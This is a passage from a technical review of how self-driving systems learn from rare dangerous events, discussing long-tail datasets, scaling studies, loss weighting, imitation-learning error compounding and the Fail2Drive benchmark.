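where the Δs are the errors along and across the direction of travel and the τs are the permitted errors. Three seconds ahead, the tolerance at normal speeds is 4 metres along and 1 metre across; at five seconds it is 7.2 and 1.8 metres. Within the tolerance the model gets the full rating, and at twice the tolerance it gets a tenth of it. The best of the three scores counts, averaged over the two times, and anything below 4 becomes a 4.

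This last rule obscures how bad the worst failures are. A model gets 4 if it turns right when every acceptable path turns left, and also if it follows a path the labellers rated 2 because it ends in a collision. Losing this detail seems odd in a dataset about dangerous situations.

The six entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail have similar scores, ranging from 7.543 for a small conventional network to 7.986 for Poutine, which builds on a vision-language model and generates written reasoning before a path. Poutine's developers also used this score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so part of its lead may come from being trained directly on the metric. Across 19 submissions, the new score correlated only mildly with displacement error. One entry, WayNet, was among the best on displacement error but well behind most others on the labellers' ratings.

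A smaller experiment is more informative about whether mined examples help. On an internal long-tail test set, Waymo's simple baseline scored 7.14. Fine-tuning it on the dataset's 2,037 hand-checked rare training scenes raised the score to 7.22. Using several cameras then raised it by the same amount, to 7.30, and sampling several answers brought it to 7.39. The training set was tiny and the scale is compressed, so this is weak evidence against mining, but it gives no reason to think that a few thousand scenes help much.

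The experiment is entirely open-loop because simulating the camera images realistically would have taken too many resources. It therefore measures whether a model proposes a good path at one critical moment, but cannot show whether the car would have got through the scene.

### Crashes recorded from the roadside

A fleet cannot reasonably collect its own serious crashes, but roadside sensors can record other people's. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (Zimmer et al., 2025) presents the TUM Traffic Accident dataset of ten real crash sequences from the A9 motorway at Munich. Four roadside cameras and lidars recorded them, by day and by night. The sequences include drivers changing lanes at speed without noticing stopped traffic, a vehicle overturning, and one catching fire.

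The dataset has 48,144 labelled frames, with nearly 295,000 boxes drawn around objects in the images and some 93,000 boxes in three dimensions, but it includes only ten crashes. Consecutive frames of a crash are a tenth of a second apart and show almost the same thing, so training on all of them still gives a network only ten examples of how a motorway crash can happen.

Zimmer and colleagues also built software to find more rare events. In 128 days of recordings, it counted about 832,000 vehicles and found 3,748 standing in a driving lane, 138 standing on the shoulder and 120 breakdowns. A fixed sensor is an efficient way to observe a lot of traffic, but only on one stretch of road. Its view is also from above and to the side, so its images can't be used directly as examples of the input a driving policy gets from a car's own cameras. They are more directly useful for learning how vehicles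 move before and during a collision.

### Somebody has to name the event

The Munich software first uses a rule to check the vehicles' paths against fixed thresholds. A trained network then examines the images to confirm an accident, but only if the rule has detected one. The developers say the rule can detect only rear-end collisions. The network would therefore never examine images of a car that hits the barrier and overturns without touching another vehicle, even if it could have recognised the accident.

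Waymo's search is much broader, but it too depends on somebody having decided that open car doors and roadside fires were worth a rule. The rules also rely on labels produced by other software, such as object types, positions and predicted movements. If that software labels a person in a costume as a bush, a search for pedestrians behaving strangely will not return the scene. The scenes that perception software handles worst are therefore among the hardest to find, unless there is some other sign of them, such as hard braking by the human driver.

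An engineer searching with a language model can type "sofa on the road" without writing a rule for sofas, but still has to think of the sofa. Koopman makes the same complaint about simulation and closed test tracks, which cover only what their designers have thought of.

Koopman's best example is from his own team, which found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. Nobody planning a data search would have listed yellow coats as a rare event. Pedestrians were plentiful in the data and yellow coats are common in the world, but the data lacked the combination because of when and where the cars had driven.

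Koopman warns that retraining on a known problem sometimes fails. He cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior harder to remove.

### Do the gains from more data reach rare cases?

An alternative to searching is to train on much more driving. In language modelling, researchers have found that a model's loss falls roughly as a power law when they increase data, model size and computing power together, so each tenfold increase in computing reduces the loss by about the same proportion. They call such patterns scaling laws.

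In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for a scaling law in driving. The Waymo team used 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by the company's safety drivers, lightly filtered for interesting and varied scenes. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million adjustable parameters, at seven levels of computing power. Each model used five seconds of positions, road layout and traffic lights to predict how up to eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds.

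Baniodeh and colleagues found that the loss fell roughly as a power law. To make the best use of extra computing power, the model should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the data on a logarithmic scale. Ten times the computing power calls for about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were about fifty times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, so they needed far more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to be trained on a lot of it to cover the less common manoeuvres. That explanation would agree with the exposure calculation, but they did not test it.

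The models also drove in simulation, where some of the surrounding vehicles replayed recordings and others reacted to the models. The number of failures fell as computing power grew. Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving therefore improved together, whereas earlier comparisons had often found that better open-loop scores did not lead to better closed-loop driving.

However, these measurements are averages and totals, so they don't show performance on rare events separately. The displacement errors are averaged over all road users in the test set. Baniodeh and colleagues do separate the loss for the car itself, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but encountering a pedestrian is not a rare event. The simulated tests come closest because they used scenes selected for interest and diversity. But a run counted as a failure if the car collided or made much less or much more progress than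 the human driver. The published curve combines all three kinds of failure, so a drop could mean fewer collisions or only less overcautious driving.

Rare cases hardly affect such a curve, just as they hardly affect the average loss in training. If long-tail scenes make up 0.03% of a test set, as in Waymo's logs, and the loss on them is twenty times the loss elsewhere, they contribute about 0.6% of the average. More data could halve the loss on all other scenes without reducing it on these, and the curve would look almost the same as if the loss had halved everywhere.

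A power law plus a constant fitted the results better than a power law alone, so the loss seems to flatten towards a floor. Part of any such floor is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what other people will do. But Baniodeh and colleagues think the size of the dataset, the overlap between examples and the simplified inputs are more likely causes. They caution that their range of computing power was too narrow to establish a power law for the driving measures.

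Models trained only on the movements of other road users, as observed by Waymo's cars, could predict the Waymo car's own movements fairly well. Ten observed miles were about as useful for training as two or three miles of a safety driver's demonstrations. Other cars in traffic can therefore provide training examples, though Waymo's own vehicles recorded all of these examples on the roads where they drove.

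Other scaling studies also emphasize overall performance. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained a policy that maps camera images directly to driving, using 16 to 8,192 hours of data, and evaluated it with standard open-loop measures. It also estimates how much more data a developer would need to reach a target score. This is useful for budgeting, but the score covers the test set as a whole, so the estimate doesn't show how much data a policy needs to learn to handle a traffic break. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines how prediction and planning each improve as the dataset grows, using both open-loop and closed-loop measures. That could help locate a weakness, but the study still varies the quantity of data and not the presence of particular events.

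The most relevant result is from a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, it used 4 million demonstrations from 23 types of scenario, 30,000 hours in all. Performance again followed a power law in the amount of data, but raising the share of long-tail scenarios improved it greatly. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* summarises the study as finding that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding scenarios at random.

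This supports mining, at least for uncommon types of event that someone has already named. With 4 million demonstrations in 23 types, even an uncommon type presumably has thousands of examples. An event that a fleet meets once in 10 million miles may have very few, and may not have been named. To find out whether more data helps with such events, researchers would have to fix a test set of them, count the similar events in each training set, and plot the errors on them separately as the training set grows. None of these studies reports that curve.

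## Why do networks learn poorly from a few rare examples?

A network learns poorly from a few recorded rare events because they barely affect the average loss it is trained to minimise. Suppose a braking network is trained on a million frames, only one of which is critical. Its error is 0.1 m/s² on each ordinary frame, a squared-error loss of 0.01, and about 3.2 m/s² on the critical frame, a loss of about 10. The critical frame then makes up about 0.1% of the total loss.

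The way networks are trained adds a second difficulty. A network improves in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of, say, 1,000 frames and computes, for each frame, the change in the network's parameters that would reduce the loss on that frame fastest. The direction of this change is the negative of the frame's gradient. The algorithm then averages the gradients and moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the average.

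With squared error, the size of a frame's gradient is proportional to its error, so the critical frame's gradient is about 32 times as large as an ordinary frame's, other things being equal. But 999 ordinary gradients in unrelated directions also add up to about 32 times a single one, because the size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. Even in the one batch in a thousand that includes the critical frame, its gradient is therefore only about as large as the noise from the other frames.

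### The curse of rarity

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) call the difficulty of learning from rare events the curse of rarity. They distinguish it from the older curse of dimensionality, in which the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Deep learning copes fairly well with many variables, for example by compressing an image into a few useful features, but much less well when almost none of the data concerns the event that matters.

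Their argument runs as follows. Let Y be one component of the gradient on a randomly drawn example X, and let μ be its true average. Training estimates μ from n examples:

$$\tilde\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i$$

Now divide all examples into normal events A and critical events B, where B makes up a share ρ of the total. Liu and Feng assume that the normal examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, because their pulls cancel out. An estimator can then replace every normal example's gradient with zero and still have the right average:

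$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\, I_B(X_i)$$

Here I_B is 1 for a critical event and 0 otherwise. The two estimators differ in how much they scatter around μ:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu) = \frac{E[Y^2]-\mu^2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{E[Y^2 I_B]-\mu^2}{n}$$

The second variance cannot be larger than the first, since it leaves out the squared gradients of the normal examples. To find out how much smaller it is, Liu and Feng add an assumption of independence: the squared gradient has the same average size among critical examples as among all examples. In that case E[Y²I_B] equals ρE[Y²], and a line of algebra gives

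$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu) \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)$$

If one example in a million is critical, using only the critical examples reduces the variance by a factor of at least a million. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a comment in Nature Communications, Liu and Feng (2024) define rarity as r = −log₁₀ρ and write this factor as 10^r, so they describe variance as growing exponentially with rarity. An event ten times as rare brings at least ten times the variance, provided the variance of the critical-only estimator stays about the same.

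Suppose every critical example contributes the same gradient, while the normal examples contribute gradients of equal size that cancel out. If ρ is one in a million, the ordinary estimator needs about 1/ρ², or a trillion, examples before its noise falls to the size of the signal. The critical-only estimator needs about 1/ρ, or a million. Those million examples contain one critical event on average, so the method greatly reduces noise but doesn't reduce the driving needed to record the event.

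### When the factor shrinks

The independence assumption is roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters are random and the network is about equally bad at everything. It stops being true once the network has learned ordinary driving, because normal examples then have small gradients and critical ones still have large gradients. If a is the average squared gradient on normal examples and b the average on critical ones, the variance falls by a factor of roughly

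$$1 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,a}{\rho\, b}$$

In the example of the million frames, b is about 1,000 times a, so the factor is about 1,000, not a million. If b were a million times a, the factor would be only 2. A 1,000-fold improvement is still very large, but 1/ρ is not the gain to expect throughout training.

The assumption that normal examples cancel out tends to hold only later in training. An untrained driving network has to learn from ordinary frames how to stay in its lane, so those frames pull consistently in that direction and begin to cancel only once it has learned. The two assumptions therefore tend to hold at different stages. Liu and Feng reply that they made both assumptions to keep the theory clean and that neither is strictly necessary in practice. The variance grows sharply with rarity as long as the normal contribution is close to zero and much smaller than the critical one.

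That reply is convincing for the task on which Liu's group first used the method. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* describes how the group trained simulated background vehicles to create dangerous situations for a car under test. The group removed the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected. Little was lost, because those stretches contain almost no information about how to endanger another car. Training a driving policy only on emergencies, however, would leave out ordinary lane keeping and most situations in which a car should not brake.

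Liu and Feng also claim that rarity itself is the difficulty, whether or not the probabilities of dangerous events form a long tail. This is right for a single kind of event, but across a whole fleet the shape of the distribution determines how many kinds of event remain unrecorded after a given distance.

The claim that progress makes the problem worse is better supported. A policy that learns from its own driving and halves its crash rate has half as many crashes to learn from in the next round. Some dangers are rarer still because they arise from a sequence of errors. One misclassified frame is usually harmless, but a run of them can be deadly, as in the Tempe crash, and a training set contains far fewer dangerous runs than dangerous-looking frames.

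### Why crashes alone are not enough

Liu and Feng argue that a critical set B containing only crashes may not work, because a network trained to lower its crash rate needs examples of success as well as failure.

A driving policy might face the same kind of emergency 84 times, swerving 80 times and crashing in 8 of them, and braking 4 times and crashing in 2. A training set of only the crashes would contain eight swerves and two stops, making swerving look more dangerous. With the near misses included, the crash rate is 10% for swerving and 50% for braking. Four stops are too few to be sure that braking is worse, but the data no longer make swerving look more dangerous. The near misses are needed to calculate these rates, and they also contain the manoeuvres that worked.

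Even a recording of a crash includes moments that are not critical. A car may drive uneventfully for 20 seconds before another vehicle cuts in. Those 20 seconds contain little information about how to avoid the crash, and Liu and Feng would leave them out of B. A person or an algorithm therefore has to decide when the situation became dangerous.

Near misses are more common than crashes, but estimates of how much more common vary widely. An early American study recorded 100 cars for a year, over about 2 million miles. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* used 68 crashes and 760 near crashes from that study after removing incomplete records, a ratio of about 11 to 1. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports hundreds of crashes and thousands of near crashes in a larger study, SHRP2. But according to Liu, near misses are a thousand times as frequent as crashes in the Michigan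 group's simulated tests.

Part of this difference probably comes from how a near crash is defined. The 100-car study counted a near crash when a driver avoided a collision with a quick evasive manoeuvre. A simulation can also count any moment when two vehicles come within a chosen distance or time of each other. A loose threshold gives more examples, but more of them resemble ordinary driving, which brings back the variance that Liu and Feng want to remove.

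The stricter definition leaves out near misses in which nobody reacts. If a driver never notices a pedestrian and misses them by half a metre, there is no evasive manoeuvre to record. If the woman in Tempe had been slightly further across the road, the Uber car might have passed behind her without braking, and a search for hard braking would have found nothing. Such a search mostly finds near misses in which somebody recognised the danger.

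*Simulating the Unseen* proposes keeping near misses whose crash probability, as estimated by a model, exceeds a threshold. It argues that crashes alone provide little Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, and that high-risk near misses add more without any further crashes. The weak point is that the model, if trained on the same sparse records, may assign a low probability to exactly the situations those records lack.

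### A claimed improvement of 90%

Liu's group published a study of near-miss training in Nature Communications in 2026. Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* reports that the group trained a vehicle's driving algorithm on both near misses and crashes and improved its safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's test track. *Self-driving cars* from UMTRI, the university's transportation research institute, adds that the method generates these situations in simulation and prioritizes them in training. *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"* (2024), a code archive from the same laboratory, probably belongs to this study.

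Neither press account gives the measure or the baseline, and a photo caption in the longer one gives the figure as "up to 90%". Safety performance could mean crashes per mile, crashes per dangerous encounter, or a score that also counts severity. The baseline matters even more, because comparing the new policy with the same policy before extra training would show only that extra training helps. To show that near misses help, the group would have to compare it with a policy given the same amount of extra training on crashes alone. Liu says that training on both crashes and near misses is more effective, which suggests that the group made such a comparison, but the 90% figure may not come from it.

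A car can also remain far from safe after a large relative improvement. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, at Mcity and found that it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. That comparison uses a human rate of 3 crashes per million miles, so Autoware crashed roughly once every 330 miles. Cutting its crash rate by 90% would still leave it at about 100 times the human rate. It isn't clear whether the near-miss study started from a system this weak.

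In the Autoware test, the car also failed when another vehicle encroached slightly while entering a small roundabout. The car tried to replan its path to keep away from the vehicle. The testers reported the problem to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. When a test track exposes a fault like this, some of the possible improvement may have nothing to do with the choice of training examples.

If the training and test situations came from similar simulators, as they easily could within one laboratory, the result would show only that the policy had learned the kinds of danger those simulators produce. That is useful, but a test on dangers from an independent source would be much stronger evidence that the policy can handle danger on the road.

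### Oversampling and weighting the loss

Developers who don't want to discard ordinary driving can keep it and make the rare examples count for more. Oversampling puts a rare frame into training more often. Weighting leaves the frame where it is and multiplies its loss by some number w:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, L(h(x_i),y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

On average, repeating a frame 1,000 times has the same effect as giving it a weight of 1,000, but the individual parameter updates differ. Oversampling spreads the frame over many batches, so it has a moderate effect on updates throughout training. Weighting produces a very large update each time one of the few batches containing the frame comes up, and this can move the parameters far from good values.

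In the set of a million frames, a weight of 1,000 would make the critical frame responsible for half of the total loss. Giving it as much weight as all the other frames together would take a weight of 999,999. At that point the weighted average is about as noisy as an average over four equally weighted examples. The standard formula for this effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

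Half of the weight is now on one recording and all its accidental details, such as the pedestrian's coat and the position of the lamp posts.

Drawing on other researchers' surveys, Liu and Feng report that rebalancing and related methods usually cope with imbalance ratios below about 1,000, whereas the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million. The threshold of 1,000 can't be exact, because the absolute number of rare examples matters too. Ten thousand rare examples among ten billion give a developer far more to work with than one among a million, although the ratio is the same.

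Heavier weights also cause false alarms. Suppose the network sees a dark shape on the motorway at night, and nothing in the image shows whether it is a pedestrian or a shadow. It is a pedestrian once in 1,000 times. The car should brake at 8 m/s² for a pedestrian and not at all for a shadow. Without weights, the network minimises the squared error by braking at 0.008 m/s² every time, which is too little to help the pedestrian. With a weight of 1,000 on the pedestrian, it minimises the error by braking at about 4 m/s² every time. This is half the braking needed for the pedestrian, and the car also brakes quite hard for the 999 shadows.

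Some false alarms may be worth accepting, because hitting a person is far worse than braking for a shadow, and a weight can reflect that. But weighting can't make the two images distinguishable. That requires a better sensor, a longer look at the shape, or more varied examples of real pedestrians. Uber's engineers dealt with false alarms by delaying hard braking for a second, which shows how badly such a trade can go.

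Training a network to fix one weakness can also disturb what it already does well. Liu describes a seesaw in which developers find a problem and train on simulated variations of it, and later another side of the same problem appears, or an entirely new one. This can happen because the average gradient over all examples is close to zero once training has settled, so the ordinary examples must balance any remaining gradient from the rare ones. Increasing the weight of the rare examples then moves the parameters in a direction that increases the loss on some ordinary examples.

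### Networks that fit every example

This assumes that the network can fit some examples better only by fitting others worse. A large network may not face that trade-off, since it can have enough parameters to fit every training example, including the rare ones. Each example's loss is then zero, so giving a rare example a weight of 1,000 doesn't change the total loss.

The effect is clearest in a simplified network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with more parameters than training examples and all parameters starting at zero. Many settings of the parameters fit all the examples exactly. Each step of training on squared error adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, so the parameters are always a combination of those inputs, and exactly one such combination fits every example. Changing the examples' weights in the loss changes how fast training reaches that combination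 but not the combination itself, so the trained network gives the same output for a new pedestrian whether the pedestrians in the training data had a weight of 1 or 1,000.

Deep networks are more complicated, but *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) reports similar behaviour in them. Weighting the loss affected the networks early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. Penalising large parameters restored some of it. Such a penalty, like stopping training early, keeps the network from fitting every training example. Reducing errors on some examples then means accepting errors on others, and the weights again influence which errors are reduced.

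Driving models probably don't fit all their data. Human drivers respond differently to the same scene, so no function of the scene can match them all, and the Waymo scaling study used models that were small for the amount of data. Weighting examples should therefore still matter for common conditions. But if developers show a network the same ten pedestrians on motorways at night thousands of times, it may simply fit those ten. The training loss for these pedestrians would then be very low, but the response to a new one would depend on how well the network generalises from ten people.

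### Training for the worst group

Weights have to come from somewhere, and choosing them by hand for dozens of conditions is guesswork. Worst-group training adjusts them automatically. Developers divide the examples into groups, such as daytime traffic, night-time pedestrians and closed lanes, and compute the average loss R_g in each group g. Training then looks for the network whose worst group does best:

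$$\min_h \max_g R_g(h)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, increases the weights of groups with high losses after every step, and uses the weighted total loss for the next step. A group of ten frames can dominate training because a group's size no longer affects its importance.

Training to minimise the worst group's loss has the same problem with large networks. If a network fits all its training examples, the worst group's training loss is near zero, like every other group's, even if the network fails on new examples from that group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this method needed stronger regularisation than usual, meaning a larger penalty on the parameters or stopping training earlier. With stronger regularisation, accuracy on the worst group improved substantially.

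Worst-group training has two more problems in driving. First, some groups have high losses because nobody could predict them well, such as traffic at a junction where drivers follow no consistent pattern. The training keeps adding weight to such a group with little improvement, which leaves less weight for groups that could improve. Second, in a group of ten frames, one wrong label can account for most of the average loss, so the training may concentrate on an annotator's mistake.

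Developers also have to assign every frame to a group. They could use the eleven categories in Waymo's long-tail dataset, but its category for foreign object debris combines flooded roads with cardboard boxes and animals. If boxes greatly outnumber floods, the category's average can look good while the network still drives into water, so worst-group training would not give the floods extra weight.

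### Subgroups that nobody labelled

In medical imaging, a cancer detector can have high overall accuracy and still consistently miss a rare, aggressive subtype. If that subtype makes up 2% of cancers, a network that misses every case of it and finds 97% of the others still finds about 95% of all cancers. Giving cancer images more weight than healthy ones doesn't help much, because the subtype still makes up only 2% of the cancers.

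In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) looked for such differences in real classifiers, including a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They measured the probability that the network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain (a tube used to treat the condition), and 0.77 for patients without one. The network had apparently learned to detect the drain as well as the disease, so it did worst on untreated patients, who have the most to gain from detection.

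All the images had the correct label for a collapsed lung, so neither weighting by label nor worst-group training on the labels would have corrected this. Someone first had to think of chest drains and mark them in the images. In driving, Koopman's team found that its perception system was missing people in yellow coats, a similar hidden subgroup within a class that had plenty of examples.

One way to work around the missing labels is to train a network once, give more weight to the examples with the highest losses, and train again. This can find a badly learned subgroup that nobody has labelled, but it also picks out mislabelled and unpredictable frames, and it misses rare examples that the first network has memorised. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* describes a more elaborate tool, Meteor, which the driver-assistance company built to search for recurring failures, such as those involving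 partly hidden pedestrians. By the company's own account, Meteor generates a hypothesis about the cause, retrieves similar scenes to test whether the weakness is systematic, and then selects examples for training. The approach depends on a failure happening more than once and on the recordings containing similar scenes.

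## Why do small gaps in the data become large errors when a learned policy drives?

A driving policy's mistakes change its next input, because each steering command partly determines what the cameras record a moment later. In contrast, a medical classifier that misreads one X-ray doesn't change the next patient's X-ray.

Suppose the human drivers in a training set almost always stay within 20 cm of the lane centre on a certain bend. A policy trained on their recordings steers slightly too little and ends up 30 cm out. Few training frames show the road from there, so the next command depends more on the network's built-in assumptions and is likely to be further off. At 50 cm there are fewer frames still, and at a metre perhaps none, although any human driver could easily steer back. The car's own errors have put it in a situation missing from its training data, even though nothing unusual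 has happened on the road. Rare events make this worse, because a car that swerves clumsily around a fallen scooter has to recover from a position that even fewer recordings show.

### How fast the errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how far such errors can compound. A drive lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The policy π chooses a different action from the expert π* with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. Its expected total cost J then satisfies

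$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

If ε is 0.0001 and T is 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the bound allows an extra cost of up to 1 out of a possible 100.

The square comes from mistakes that the car never recovers from. In the worst case, all of the policy's mistakes fall on the first step. An average error of 0.0001 over 100 steps then means a 1% chance of a mistake at that step, after which the car may incur the full cost of 1 at all 100 steps. The expected total cost can therefore reach 1% of 100, or 1.

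The outlook is better if the policy has a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound for this case:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the same numbers give a bound of 0.01, a hundredth of the earlier one.

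Both formulas are upper limits, and a policy may do much better than either. The first becomes useless on longer drives because at T = 10,000, or about 17 minutes, it allows a cost of 10,000, the maximum possible. The second helps only if the car can recover from mistakes. If one wrong action can send it through a barrier, u may be as large as 100, and the bound returns to 1. The two ε's also measure different things, and 0.0001 is harder to achieve in the situations the policy itself encounters.

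Like the average loss in training, either ε can also hide a rare condition in which the policy always fails.

These bounds count an action as either right or wrong, so they would count nearly all of a network's steering as wrong, because it almost never matches a human's steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. An error that grows by 5% a step, for example, is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

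Their proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's recordings. The corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other, so a smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will make large errors in one of them. These systems are deliberately difficult, and the learner isn't given their physics, whereas carmakers know quite well how a car responds to its steering. So the result shows that low error on the recordings guarantees little, but it doesn't show that real cars drift exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary imitation avoids the problem if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over different situations.

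### Recording the way back

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to collect the missing situations. An expert drives, and developers train a first policy on the recordings. They let this policy drive and record the situations it reaches, and the expert labels each one with the action he or she would have taken. The developers add these examples to the dataset, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat. They keep the policy that does best in validation. In early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy doesn't collect situations that a better one would never reach.

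DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a kart in a racing game. It is less attractive on public roads, because the policy would make mistakes in traffic while still being trained. The expert also has to give the correct steering angle without feeling the car respond.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, avoided this by adding artificial disturbances to recorded paths. The Waymo team had about 60 days of human driving. Its network received a drawing of the scene from above, with boxes for other road users, so the team could redraw the scene from a shifted position, which would have been difficult with camera images.

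The team made each disturbed example by moving the car at the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis and turning it by up to 60 degrees. Software then fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the new midpoint, to the original end, so that the second half showed how to return to the recorded path. These examples had a tenth of the normal weight, to keep the network from learning to drive erratically. Some disturbed paths hit other vehicles or left the road. The team added losses that penalise both, and in the full version it switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples.

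In 20 simulated approaches to a bend, each starting away from the lane centre, plain imitation never recovered. Adding the disturbed paths led to recovery in half of the runs, those with lower starting speeds, and the full version recovered in all of them. In another 20 runs, the full version hit a parked car twice, compared with about ten times for each of the other versions. This is a small sample, and some of the approaches were too fast for any driver to avoid the car.

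Both methods supply situations that the car's own errors create, but not rare events with other causes, such as a pedestrian walking onto a motorway. Bansal and colleagues report that their model was sometimes too aggressive in rare situations, for example when it tried to pass a slow vehicle, and they expected that such cases would need exploration in simulation.

### Braking because the car is already slow

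A policy can also match the recordings for the wrong reason. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds before a stop sign, and the car records ten frames a second. In 29 of the 30 braking frames, the driver was already braking one frame earlier. A policy that repeats the previous action gets those 29 frames right. It is wrong only in the first frame, when the driver responds to the sign. When the policy drives, no human starts the braking, so the car never stops.

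Bansal and colleagues describe this problem in their network, which received the car's past motion as an input. The network could learn to stop for a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down. They removed the past motion from half the training examples, which forced the network to rely on other cues for stopping.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) named the general problem causal misidentification, but tested its remedy only in simplified settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats copying the previous action as a common special case of this problem. Researchers are still looking for better remedies. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where people look to guide the network towards the relevant parts of an image.

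More recordings of ordinary driving would not remove the coincidence, because human drivers who are braking were nearly always braking a tenth of a second earlier. DAgger can remove it because when the policy approaches a stop sign without slowing, the expert labels those frames with braking. The dataset then includes examples of cars that should brake but have not started.

### Fail2Drive

Shortcuts like this are hard to detect if the test contains the same coincidences as the training data. The usual tests in CARLA, an open simulator popular with driving researchers, reuse objects and scenarios the models trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) therefore introduces 100 pairs of CARLA routes, which average about 220 metres in length. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one is familiar and the other contains a deliberate change. Developers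 may not train on the changed routes.

The 17 kinds of change fall into four groups. Robustness changes, such as roadworks in a neighbouring lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop, need no reaction. Lateral changes require the car to steer around something unfamiliar, such as a badly parked vehicle or a construction site without its usual cones. Longitudinal changes require it to slow down or stop, perhaps for an animal instead of a pedestrian, or for a car whose brake lights don't work. Behavioural changes require behaviour that is rare in the training data, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following people who are walking in the lane.

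The driving score (DS) multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian halves it, so a car can knock somebody down and still score 50. The success rate (SR) is stricter, since it counts only routes completed without any infraction. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$HM = \frac{2 \cdot DS \cdot SR}{DS + SR}$$

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models and a rule-based expert three times each.

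| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
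| Rule-based expert | True simulator data | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

The learned models' scores fell by 16.3% on average, and their success rates fell by 22.8%. TransFuser++ scored highest of the seven on the changed routes. Orion's score fell only slightly, but this is weak evidence that it generalises well, because it already did badly on the familiar routes. The expert's result shows that the changed routes are solvable, but not that written rules generalise better, since the team had extended the expert's rules to handle these scenarios.

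The four models that scored above 70 on familiar routes lost an average of 53.6% under behavioural changes, 33.6% under lateral ones, 7.2% under longitudinal ones and about 4% under robustness. The models often failed to stop when trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, and none of the four completed a route without an infraction when a wall blocked it. Most walls carried a printed picture of a road, which SimLingo followed as if it were real, but one was plain brick. SimLingo also collided in 87% of its runs behind pedestrians walking in the lane.

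The 53.6% figure combines the effect of unfamiliar situations with the effect of harder ones. For the blocked roads, the walls and the pedestrians in the lane, the familiar version is the same route with no obstacle, so a model that failed might also have failed with an obstacle it knew.

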